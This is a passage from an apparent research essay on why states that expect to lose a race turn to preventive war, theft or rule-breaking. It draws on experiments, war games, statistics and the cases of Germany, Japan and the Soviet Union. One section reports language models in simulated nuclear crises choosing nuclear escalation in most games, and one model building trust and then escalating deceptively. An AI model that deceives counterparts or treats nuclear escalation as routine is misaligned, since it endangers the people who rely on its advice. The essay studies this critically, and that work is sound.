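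These patterns are facilitators' observations, not rates from a controlled trial, so they do not establish how much more often teams turned to theft or force when losing than when winning. To measure this, the organisers would have to run the same scenario many times and change only which team was behind. The facilitators also decide what the technology can do. If they tell players that the first superintelligence will dominate the world, a desperate reaction from the other teams partly reflects that instruction.

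War games can also exaggerate recklessness because players know that the exercise will stop after a few hours, and a team that launches an attack on the last turn does not have to live with the consequences. Cooperation collapses in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. But a player may also hold back to avoid looking foolish or bloodthirsty in front of colleagues.

### Language models as players

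Language models are attractive for war-game research because they can play the same game many times at little cost. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports 21 games with 329 turns in total. The disputes were over borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. Each turn, a model could choose from a ladder of actions that included surrender, diplomatic protest and all-out nuclear war.

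At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for threats, which would be a much milder finding. But according to Payne's own summary, reproduced in Belshaw's *It's so over*, such weapons were used in almost all the games. In three-quarters of the games, the rivals went on to threaten strategic strikes. The models expressed little horror at the prospect, even when reminded of the consequences.

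According to a short summary on the website AI Catalog, GPT-5.2 played cautiously and gave moral reasons, but changed suddenly under the pressure of a deadline. The race models predict similar behaviour from a party with one last chance to avoid defeat. This evidence is thin because it comes from one AI model in a handful of games, and a deadline is not the same as an expected defeat. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give the same model the same deadline when it was winning.

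Generalising is also risky because the models behaved differently. According to the same summary, Claude built trust while the stakes were low, then escalated deceptively as the conflict grew. If the outcome depends this much on the model, it reflects the model's training as well as the logic of the crisis.

The simulation is even weaker evidence about governments. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite crises in Cuba, Berlin and elsewhere, so a player that uses one in nearly every crisis is a poor stand-in for a head of government. Models generate their moves from patterns in text and training, and unlike human leaders, they have no families or cities to lose. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suspects that the problem goes beyond a lack of emotion and that models may not understand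 stakes as people do. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science published *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

Payne does not expect anyone to hand a chatbot control of nuclear missiles. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. A government that fears losing a race might therefore consult a system that treats escalation as an ordinary option. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is more hopeful. It predicts that such simulations will change how people think about escalation and bargaining, with humans still making the decisions. The advice's influence would depend on whether leaders treat it as a forecast or as one argument among several.

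### From the laboratory to a government

Laboratory experiments are best at establishing causes. The students in Nanjing did not choose how costly fighting would be, so the difference between 27 and 72 per cent must come mainly from the cost itself. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because governments that expect a ruinous war differ in many other ways from those that expect a war that does little damage. War games include the alliances, bureaucracy and confusion that laboratory experiments leave out, but they change so many things at once that researchers can rarely tell which ones mattered. They are better for discovering moves nobody had thought of than for measuring how likely those moves are.

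The most obvious weakness of the laboratory experiments is their low stakes. Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives in a war between the United States and China. But higher stakes would not necessarily make people more peaceful. They would increase the losses from attacking, which deterred many attacks in the experiments, but they would also make a decisive defeat far worse than a bad offer in Nanjing. No experiment has made both kinds of loss large enough to show which would matter more.

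Students may also differ from the people who would make such decisions in reality. Tingley expects officials who have experienced shifts in power to behave more as the theory predicts, which in his long game would mean more attacks. He also cites research in which conservatives supported preventive action more than others did, and his own students leaned left. But an official usually cannot start a war alone. Advisers, generals and allies may object, whereas the students in these bargaining and arms-race games could act without persuading anyone.

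The theory ranks situations by danger fairly well but predicts the amount of violence badly. Players often kept the peace when it predicted certain war, helped by conversation or a sense of fairness, and many fought when it predicted peace, out of fear or because an offer offended them. In the smaller-shift version in Nanjing, rising players who offered everything they had in the first stage, more than the theory required, still faced an attack a quarter of the time. A leader in a technology race therefore cannot rely on a rival's self-interest to prevent conflict.

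## Statistical studies of power shifts and first strikes

The historical record can show how often governments that risked losing armies and cities attacked a rival that was about to overtake them. Some researchers list past wars and count how many began as preventive or preemptive attacks, while others list pairs of states whose relative power was changing and count how many went to war. The second approach is more useful for judging what a losing party is likely to do, because fear of decline could be a cause of many wars even if it very rarely leads to war.

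### Wars that began from fear

Preemptive wars are very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined the wars between states since 1816 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is about 4 per cent of the 79 wars between states that a standard list records up to 1997. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, explains that preemptive wars are rare because governments seldom know whether a rival is mobilising to attack or to defend itself. A country that strikes first can also lose friends. In October 1973 Israel's leaders learned hours ahead that an attack was coming but did not strike first, partly to keep American support.

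There are only three cases, so the rate would fall by a third if new documents showed that Israel's leaders had not expected an Egyptian attack in 1967.

Preventive wars seem to be more common, although they are harder to identify. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used databases that record who attacked first in each of the 79 wars and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. He treated all other states as content with that order, and assumed that any content state that attacked a revisionist one did so out of fear. He also compared the two sides' power using an index that combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending.

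| Who attacked whom | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? | Attacker's average share of the two sides' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist attacked content state | 53 | No | 70% |
| Content state attacked revisionist | 15 | Yes | 45% |
| Revisionist attacked revisionist | 9 | Possibly | 52% (with the row below) |
| Content state attacked content state | 2 | Probably | 52% (with the row above) |

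The clear cases make up 19 per cent of the wars, and including the uncertain ones raises this to 33 per cent. Lindley's best estimate is 29 per cent. The attackers in the last two rows were on average nearly as weak as those in the second row, which suggested to him that about eight of those 11 wars also began from fear. He could not separate preventive from preemptive wars because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was. But if Reiter is right that only three wars were preemptive, most of Lindley's must have been preventive.

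The attackers Lindley classed as fearful won 47 per cent of their wars, while revisionists that attacked content states won 66 per cent. He takes the fearful attackers' weakness as a sign of desperation, but on average they were only slightly weaker than their targets. This fits the bargaining models' prediction that a declining party attacks while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Lindley infers motives from who attacked whom, which sometimes gives odd results. The databases list North Vietnam as revisionist and the United States as the attacker, so the Vietnam War counts as preemptive or preventive. Lindley acknowledges that many analysts would hesitate to call it either. He left it in because changing individual cases would look like manipulation, and because he expected errors in the two directions to cancel out. They may not cancel out, because a government that wants new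 territory and also fears a rising neighbour counts as revisionist. If it attacks a state content with the status quo, the war is not counted as preemptive or preventive, even if fear was part of the motive.

### When a rival was rising

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, studied pairs of states, including pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. Using a measurable definition of the preventive motive, he counted how often it was present when wars broke out and estimated its effect on the chance of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect. A historian who looked only at wars would often find governments that feared decline and might conclude that this fear had caused the wars, because he would miss the governments that had the same fear and stayed at peace.

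One possible reason for the null result is that a state's current power is a poor guide to the power leaders expect it to have. A state that looks weak may be about to grow quickly, while one that has already grown strong may have stopped rising. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used the predictions to estimate its future chance of winning a war against another state. When that chance rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's argument implies.

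This is better evidence for the preventive motive than Lindley's count, because it includes the pairs that stayed at peace. It still uses a statistical forecast as a stand-in for what leaders believed. American leaders, for instance, misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb, so an accurate forecast would not have matched what they believed.

The risk of war can also rise and still be small. Suppose one pair of rivals in 1,000 goes to war in a given year, and an expected power shift triples that risk. Of every 1,000 pairs facing such a shift, 997 would still avoid war that year. The risk accumulates if the shift takes decades, but most of these pairs would still get through it without a war.

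*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's data on major powers and presents evidence that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt. Two states facing the same shift in power may therefore respond differently if one is under more financial strain.

### Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases

The political scientist Graham Allison reported a much higher and better-known figure in *Destined for War* (2017). Using leading historians' accounts, he looked for every case since about 1500 in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. He found 16, of which 12 ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s.

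Researchers applying Allison's rule can disagree about which powers were major, which was ruling and whether one threatened to displace the other. The political scientist Steve Chan criticises both the choice and the coding of the cases in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020). Allison counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a war between a rising and a ruling power, although the American economy was several times larger and Japan was in no position to displace the United States. Allison also includes Germany's peaceful rise since the 1990s, although few people would say that Germany threatened to displace Britain or France by force.

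The list also does not separate preventive attacks from other wars, because it records only whether a war occurred, not whether the declining side started it or why. The First World War is listed as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, although in Fearon's account Germany was declining relative to Russia.

Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, 12 wars would be compatible with an underlying rate of war from about 48 to 93 per cent. Both cases that began after 1945 ended without war, and nuclear weapons may have changed the odds. Allison's count supports the claim that such transitions have often been dangerous, but it cannot show how likely a particular losing party is to attack.

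### Arms races

In an arms race both sides are building up, so it may not be clear which is losing. In the late 1970s, Michael Wallace studied 99 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which the sides had been racing, but only three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate disputes, so that a few very large wars produced most of the effect. When Paul Diehl recounted with different rules in 1983, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war.

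Both men started from disputes that had already broken out, so they left out arms races that had kept the peace. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They looked for periods between 1816 and 1993 when two states that regarded each other as strategic rivals both rapidly increased their military spending or personnel for several years running. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into a militarised dispute and to go to war. This counts against the idea that arms races usually deter war, but it does not prove that they cause it, since governments that expect a war also buy weapons.

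### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes more closely resemble a race for a decisive technology. According to political scientist Jack Levy's 2011 analysis of preventive war, a limited shift in power most often provokes an attack when it would take a rival across a military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. A state watching a rival's nuclear programme can anticipate when it will cross that threshold.

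Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found this was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign-policy interests diverged, and if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 on the scale of their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. Plausible values run from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

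All these states saw a rival approaching the same weapon but responded differently, so a coming shift in power is not enough on its own to provoke an attack. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Every strike on a state without the bomb hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Britain, France, India and Australia built or considered building nuclear weapons.

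Statistical evidence and case histories differ on whether the likely consequences of an attack deter states. In the working-paper version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann reports that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because of the likely military losses, and that India held back from attacking Pakistan's partly for fear of condemnation. One explanation is that governments decide whether to draw up plans based on the threat, and whether to carry them out based on the likely consequences. A study that counts attacks seriously considered as well as those carried out would detect the effect of the threat more easily.

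By a rough count, Fuhrmann's survey, which runs to about 2012, describes ten nuclear programmes in countries without the bomb that another state attacked or seriously considered attacking.

| Outcome by 2012 | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Attacked | Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria |
| Attack considered but not carried out | Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China, North Korea |

Many of these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel did attack in June 2025, but only after the two countries had fired on each other directly in 2024. The 2012 forecast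 now looks too reassuring, but the attack fits the finding about past conflict.

Governments have also considered attacking rivals that already had nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. Bas and Coe's model assumes that the danger of attack ends once the weapon exists, which is too optimistic if the losing side thinks it can still destroy a small arsenal.

### Cases that never reach the data

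The war databases include only conflicts with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor is one of the clearest preventive attacks on record, but it killed only ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, so it is not among the 79 wars. A party that chooses a limited strike over a war will therefore look peaceful in most of these studies.

Successful bargaining also removes cases from the data. In 1994 the United States was "prepared to risk a war" over North Korea's nuclear programme, as its defence secretary, William Perry, later put it. A deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for a time. A list of wars does not distinguish that year from one in which nobody felt threatened, although Fuhrmann's survey does include the crisis. Deterrence can remove a case even earlier, because a government that expects to be bombed may never start a weapons programme,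 which leaves no programme or attack to record.

Covert acts are the hardest to count. Security researchers found Stuxnet, the computer code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, in 2010 because it had spread beyond its target. Otherwise, Iran might have gone on blaming faulty equipment. The figures for open attack are therefore a poor guide to how often losing parties turn to theft or sabotage, which take fewer resources and are easier to deny.

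### From gradual shifts to a sudden one

Most of the power shifts in these studies are small and slow. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Lindley's power index also measures things that change over years, such as population and steel output. A country's first atomic bomb would affect the index only through military budgets and staffing, and a lead in software might barely change it.

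A larger sample of gradual shifts would not solve the problem, because the bargaining models do not predict that danger rises steadily with the size of the shift. In the earlier example, a deal stayed possible until the declining side's chance of winning a war fell below about 0.28. A researcher whose data contained only smaller shifts might find no wars and conclude that power shifts were harmless. If most real shifts stayed below such a threshold, we would expect Lemke's null result. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. The paper uses its historical data to test the effect of debt, so this prediction remains untested.

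The nuclear cases are the best available guide, and they suggest that an attack is a serious possibility but not the normal response. Four attacks on ten programmes would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. The ten are not a random sample, because the count leaves out all the programmes that no rival thought worth attacking. Some of the attacks also came in the middle of a war, and most of the programmes did not threaten to give their owner lasting dominance over every other state.

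A very fast shift might also leave the losing side without the time or the forces to attack successfully. The American atomic bomb of 1945 is the nearest precedent for a sudden advantage over everyone else. The Soviet Union knew of the project through its spies, and it built its own bomb but did not attack the United States. However, it was exhausted by war and had no practical way to reach American laboratories with bombers, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a rival capable of attacking would do.

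## Germany, Japan and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Diaries, memoranda and minutes sometimes show what a government believed when it decided to break a rule, which can't be learned from statistics on whether declining states fight more often. The papers of German leaders in the First World War and Japanese leaders in 1941 record a fear that a rival was pulling ahead, but the Soviet record from the 1970s is much sparser.

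### Germany in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. A week later Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary did against Serbia, even if this led to war with Russia, Serbia's protector. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".

Fearon's example of the commitment problem is German leaders' fear of growing Russian power. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border under a programme due to finish around 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, and faster Russian mobilisation would ruin that plan. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, reconstructs the thinking of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, largely from the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler. In early July Bethmann said that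 Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its railways in Poland, and the next day he added that "the future belongs to Russia".

That spring, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the generals claiming that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!"

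Riezler's diary is a disputed source. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, the original entries for July 1914 have not survived, and historians have only his later reworking. Moltke's remark and Bethmann's admission come from other papers, but they are also reports of private conversations. Two general staff studies, on Russia's railways and its growing power, are firmer evidence. Jarausch found that they reached a senior Foreign Office official the day before he met the Austrian envoy who had come to ask for support.

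On Jarausch's reading, Bethmann took a calculated risk. He hoped for a quick local war that would humiliate Serbia and split Russia from France. He would accept a war against Russia and France, which the generals expected to win, but he dreaded British intervention. Austria-Hungary reasoned similarly. Mombauer (2018) reports in *July Crisis 1914* that its ministers discussed the risk of war with Russia on 7 July and that the foreign minister preferred to act before their enemies grew stronger. They agreed to send Serbia demands it would almost certainly refuse.

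By the end of July, Germany's leaders feared an imminent war as well as long-term decline. On 29 July, Moltke pressed Bethmann to mobilise against Russia, although this would probably bring in France (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Germany then invaded France through Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had guaranteed by treaty in 1839. Bethmann told the German parliament that the invasion was wrong but necessary. The invasion brought Britain into the war, and Germany lost in 1918.

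In 1914, German planners expected Russia to become too strong to fight by 1917. Russia collapsed that year instead, but this doesn't prove that their forecast was wrong, because the war helped to destroy the Russian state.

### How much the fear of Russia mattered

Historians disagree about what this fear led Germany to do. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In his view, its unstable regime pursued an aggressive policy and wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate his thesis. Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking in Russia and France, and he doubts that domestic pressure drove German policy. Dale Copeland replies that Russia and France mobilised only because they thought war was days away, while Germany preferred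 a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia.

Copeland and Jarausch therefore disagree about which outcome Germany wanted most. In Copeland's account, German leaders used the crisis to start a war they already wanted, while in Jarausch's they would have been content with a diplomatic victory, and fear of Russia made them readier to gamble on getting one. Both think the expectation of decline mattered, but only Copeland treats it as the main cause of the war.

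Stephen Schuker questions whether Germany faced a real threat. Its leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile, and he objects to calling a war preventive when the danger was so vague. Robert Jervis thinks their fears were not unreasonable. The commitment problem requires only that Germany believed a stronger Russia might use its strength, although Schuker's point makes the case look more like misjudgement.

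Germany's behaviour before 1914 suggests that fear of decline alone was not enough to make it start a war. *The War Council (December 1912)*, from German History in Documents and Images, records a meeting with the Kaiser at which Moltke wanted war "the sooner, the better" because Germany's opponents were arming faster. The navy wanted to wait another 18 months, and no war followed. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint. As late as June 1914 he rejected a preventive strike, saying it would topple several thrones, so it is unlikely that he wanted a war to strengthen the monarchy at home.

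The assassination gave Germany an occasion for war in which its ally was certain to fight. Mombauer notes that German leaders welcomed this because they had been less sure of Austria-Hungary's help in earlier crises. Bargaining models explain why governments might fail to reach a deal, but Trachtenberg is struck by how little anyone discussed possible terms until the last days of the July 1914 crisis.

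### The submarine decision of 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany was not losing on the battlefield, but its enemies had more people and money, and the British blockade was causing hunger at home. German submarines could sink ships carrying food and weapons to Britain, but the laws of war required them to stop an unarmed merchant ship first and see to the safety of its crew. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shoot. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking ships without warning, including those of neutral countries such as the United States.

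*Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)* (Holtzendorff, 1916) sets out the navy's case. Holtzendorff, the chief of the admiralty staff, wrote this secret memorandum to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who led the army. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain and compared what two kinds of campaign could do to it in five months.

| Effect over five months | Restricted campaign | Unrestricted campaign |
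|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 2 million tons | 3 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | None counted | 1.2 million tons |
| Share of Britain's shipping lost | About 18% | About 39% |

In his forecast for the unrestricted campaign, Holtzendorff assumed that submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and that two-fifths of neutral shipping would stay away. A poor world harvest would also force Britain to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up more ships. He promised that Britain would have to sue for peace within five months if the campaign began by 1 February. Otherwise all sides would fight to exhaustion, which he thought would be disastrous for Germany. He called the campaign the last opportunity and accepted the risk of war with the United States, "for no other choice remains to us".

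The documents in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) show how Germany decided on unrestricted submarine warfare. The military leaders agreed on the campaign on 8 January 1917 and planned to have Bethmann replaced if he refused to cooperate. When he met the Kaiser and the commanders the next day, he said that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or fail, and that failure would mean the worst possible end. But he had no prospect of peace to offer instead, so he did not oppose it. His position was already weaker because the Centre Party had resolved the previous October to support unrestricted submarine warfare whenever the army asked for it, which gave the army a majority in parliament.

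For several months the submarines sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had forecast, and in April 1917 they sank more than 800,000 tons. But Britain did not sue for peace. It sent merchant ships in convoys with naval escorts, and it later rationed food, although Holtzendorff had claimed it lacked the officials and discipline to do so. The United States declared war on 6 April. About two million American troops reached France before the war ended, although Holtzendorff had expected a shortage of ships to keep them at home.

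The decision resembles the gamble of a party that is behind in a race, but its supporters understated how much Germany still had to lose. Germany still occupied Belgium and much of eastern Europe, and a compromise peace in 1917 would almost certainly have been better than the terms it had to accept in 1919.

Such a peace may have been possible, though nobody knows whether Britain and France would have accepted terms that Germany could also accept. President Wilson had proposed in December that the warring sides state their terms, after Germany had encouraged him to mediate. He renewed the offer in late January, when some submarines had already left port with their orders. The committee of the German parliament that investigated the decision in 1920 concluded, with one member dissenting, that the submarine campaign had wrecked Wilson's effort. The former vice-chancellor Karl Helfferich, who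 had opposed the campaign, nonetheless told the committee that Germany had good reason to distrust Wilson.

Germany gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917, after its position had improved. In August 1916 Romania had just joined its enemies, and the army said it was too early for such a campaign because Germany could not cope if more neutral countries turned hostile. By January Germany had defeated Romania and built more submarines, but its long-term outlook was still bad. This matches the bargaining models, in which a party is most dangerous when it is still strong but expects to weaken.

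The commanders also undervalued waiting. Revolution broke out in Russia in March 1917, two months after the decision. Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, later suggested that he would have voted differently if Bethmann had said that an enemy might collapse. Bethmann replied that both men had known a revolution was possible, but that neither could have known when it would come.

### Japan and the naval treaties

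The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships and aircraft carriers for every five that the United States or Britain had. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio because they believed their fleet had to be 70 per cent as large as the American one, rather than 60 per cent, to win a battle near Japan. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. Leaving was lawful, although by then Japanese designers were working on battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

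Japan's decision to leave the naval treaties was probably a mistake. American industry was roughly ten times the size of Japan's, so the treaties had protected Japan from a shipbuilding race it could not win. Domestic politics explains the decision better than strategy does. Officers who regarded the treaties' fleet ratio as a national insult had gained control of the navy and pushed out many of the admirals who supported the treaties.

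The United States began to use its advantage in earnest after Germany defeated France in 1940. That July Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from a little over 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

### How the embargo shortened the time to decide

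Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and the oil shipments stopped. Britain joined the embargo, as did the Dutch, who controlled the oil of the East Indies. Japanese leaders estimated that their reserves would last two years at most.

Judging by the naval ratios alone, Japan could have waited until the end of 1942 and lost only a few percentage points of relative strength. The embargo made waiting much more damaging, because Japan would have burned at least half of its oil by then. It therefore shortened the shift in power from several years to months, and under Powell's condition a faster shift is harder to offset with a deal.

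Japan's leaders expressed little confidence in the recorded meetings that autumn. At the end of July Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, had told the emperor that he was not certain of victory. On 1 November he nevertheless argued that Japan had to fight now, since no better time would come. Four days later the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Their plan was to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia, defend a ring of islands and wait for the United States to tire of the war. The plan depended heavily on Germany defeating Britain.

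On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. A 1907 convention required states to give warning before starting a war. Japan's message breaking off negotiations did not declare war, and it reached the American secretary of state about an hour after the bombing began. Japan took the oilfields within months, but it lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942 and surrendered in August 1945.

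The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by HistoryNet, considers the common description of the attack as irrational "highly misleading" because Japanese leaders consciously weighed their choices. In mid-1941 they could fight, face economic ruin or accept the American demand to leave China. A promise of oil in return for withdrawal would also have faced the commitment problem. Japan would have given up its position in China while still depending on American oil, and the United States could have stopped the shipments again whenever it wanted more concessions.

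That explains why the choices looked so bad, but not why leaving China was unacceptable. The army had staked its reputation on the war there and could bring down any cabinet that tried to end it. The navy had spent years demanding money to prepare for war with the United States, so its leaders found it hard to admit they could not win one. Smethurst (2012), in *Japan, the United States, and the Road to World War II*, asks how far nationalism, a coercive social order and inequality also account for Japan's wars. Leaving China would have humiliated the men in charge, but Japan would have survived as an independent country.

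Misjudgement in Washington may also have played a part. *Unconscious Provocations* blames the war on brinkmanship and misguided policy, and argues that deterrence fails when its target sees no good options. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to cut off all of Japan's oil. Cohen, in *Wondering Out Loud*, describes an embargo that was supposed to be limited and stresses Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson's role in applying it. Lehmann (2009) finds instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating back to the end of the First World War. If Cohen is right, Japan went to war under a deadline that Roosevelt had not intended to set.

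### The Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban

In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, then changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that, according to NDU Press (2023), aimed to turn anthrax and smallpox into weapons.

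Soviet scientists had reason to think that their country was behind in biology. Until the mid-1960s the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the field had suffered badly. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others told the leadership that the West was well ahead in molecular biology and that the new methods could produce new weapons. They also had an interest in making this case, because military money could rebuild their field.

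Soviet officials also suspected that the United States was cheating. American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion by feeding them false reports of a secret American programme, some through a Soviet general working for the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have strengthened a belief Soviet officials already held. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also conclude that the Soviet Union seems to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

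The convention had no inspectors, and a member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Without inspections, cheating was safer and Soviet officials had no reliable way to discover that their suspicions were false. In a trust dilemma, inspections could have solved both problems. But the Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory, which suggests that it valued secrecy more than reassurance.

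The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so suspicion and scientific weakness can't explain why it existed. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union had read an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol, as a ban only on using such weapons first, and had gone on developing them. By 1972 the Soviet Union had institutes and staff for this work, and military officials who wanted to keep both. Its nuclear arsenal was roughly equal to the American one, so a lag in biology did not threaten it with imminent defeat.

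Soviet motives remain uncertain because historians have no Soviet document equivalent to Holtzendorff's memorandum. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former scientists and others than from declassified official records, and those scientists may have preferred to remember their work as defensive.

The Soviet programme brought no known military advantage. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the breach of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992.

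### Which explanation fits

The table sets each decision against the three explanations.

| Decision | Commitment problem | Gamble with little left to lose | Domestic politics or misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Strong: Russia could not promise to stay restrained once stronger | Weak: the generals still expected to win | Moderate: Bethmann hoped the war would stay local |
| Germany, 1917 | Weak: the obstacle was finding terms at all | Strong, although leaders exaggerated how little they had to lose | Strong: the army could override the chancellor, and the navy's forecast failed |
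| Japan, 1941 | Strong: any deal would have left the oil supply in American hands | Strong: planners doubted they could win a long war | Strong: the army refused to leave China |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | Weak: no expected defeat drove the decision | Weak: it had nuclear parity | Strong: false beliefs about American cheating, and institutions that wanted to survive |

Japan is the clearest case of a government that broke the rules because it expected to lose, but it had helped to put itself in that position by leaving the treaty that limited American shipbuilding and provoking the embargo with its advance into Indochina. The Soviet programme is the weakest case. The Soviet government feared only that it would fall behind in one science, and it broke a treaty because cheating was easy to hide and it believed its rival was cheating too.

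In Germany and Japan, the forecasts came from people who wanted the war or would otherwise have had to explain why their forces could not fight it. Holtzendorff promised victory in five months, while Nagano said only that waiting would be worse. No one outside the armed forces in either government had the standing to reject these estimates, so the expected loss looked more certain, and the gamble more promising, than they were.

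The Soviet Union also shows that decline need not lead to a desperate act. In the late 1980s it was falling behind the United States economically and technologically and losing control of eastern Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev let the region's communist governments fall and signed arms treaties with intrusive inspections. The country still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so he had little reason to fear that a stronger United States would invade. German leaders in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 had no comparable protection.

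## Theft, sabotage and attack in the nuclear race, 1945 to 2026

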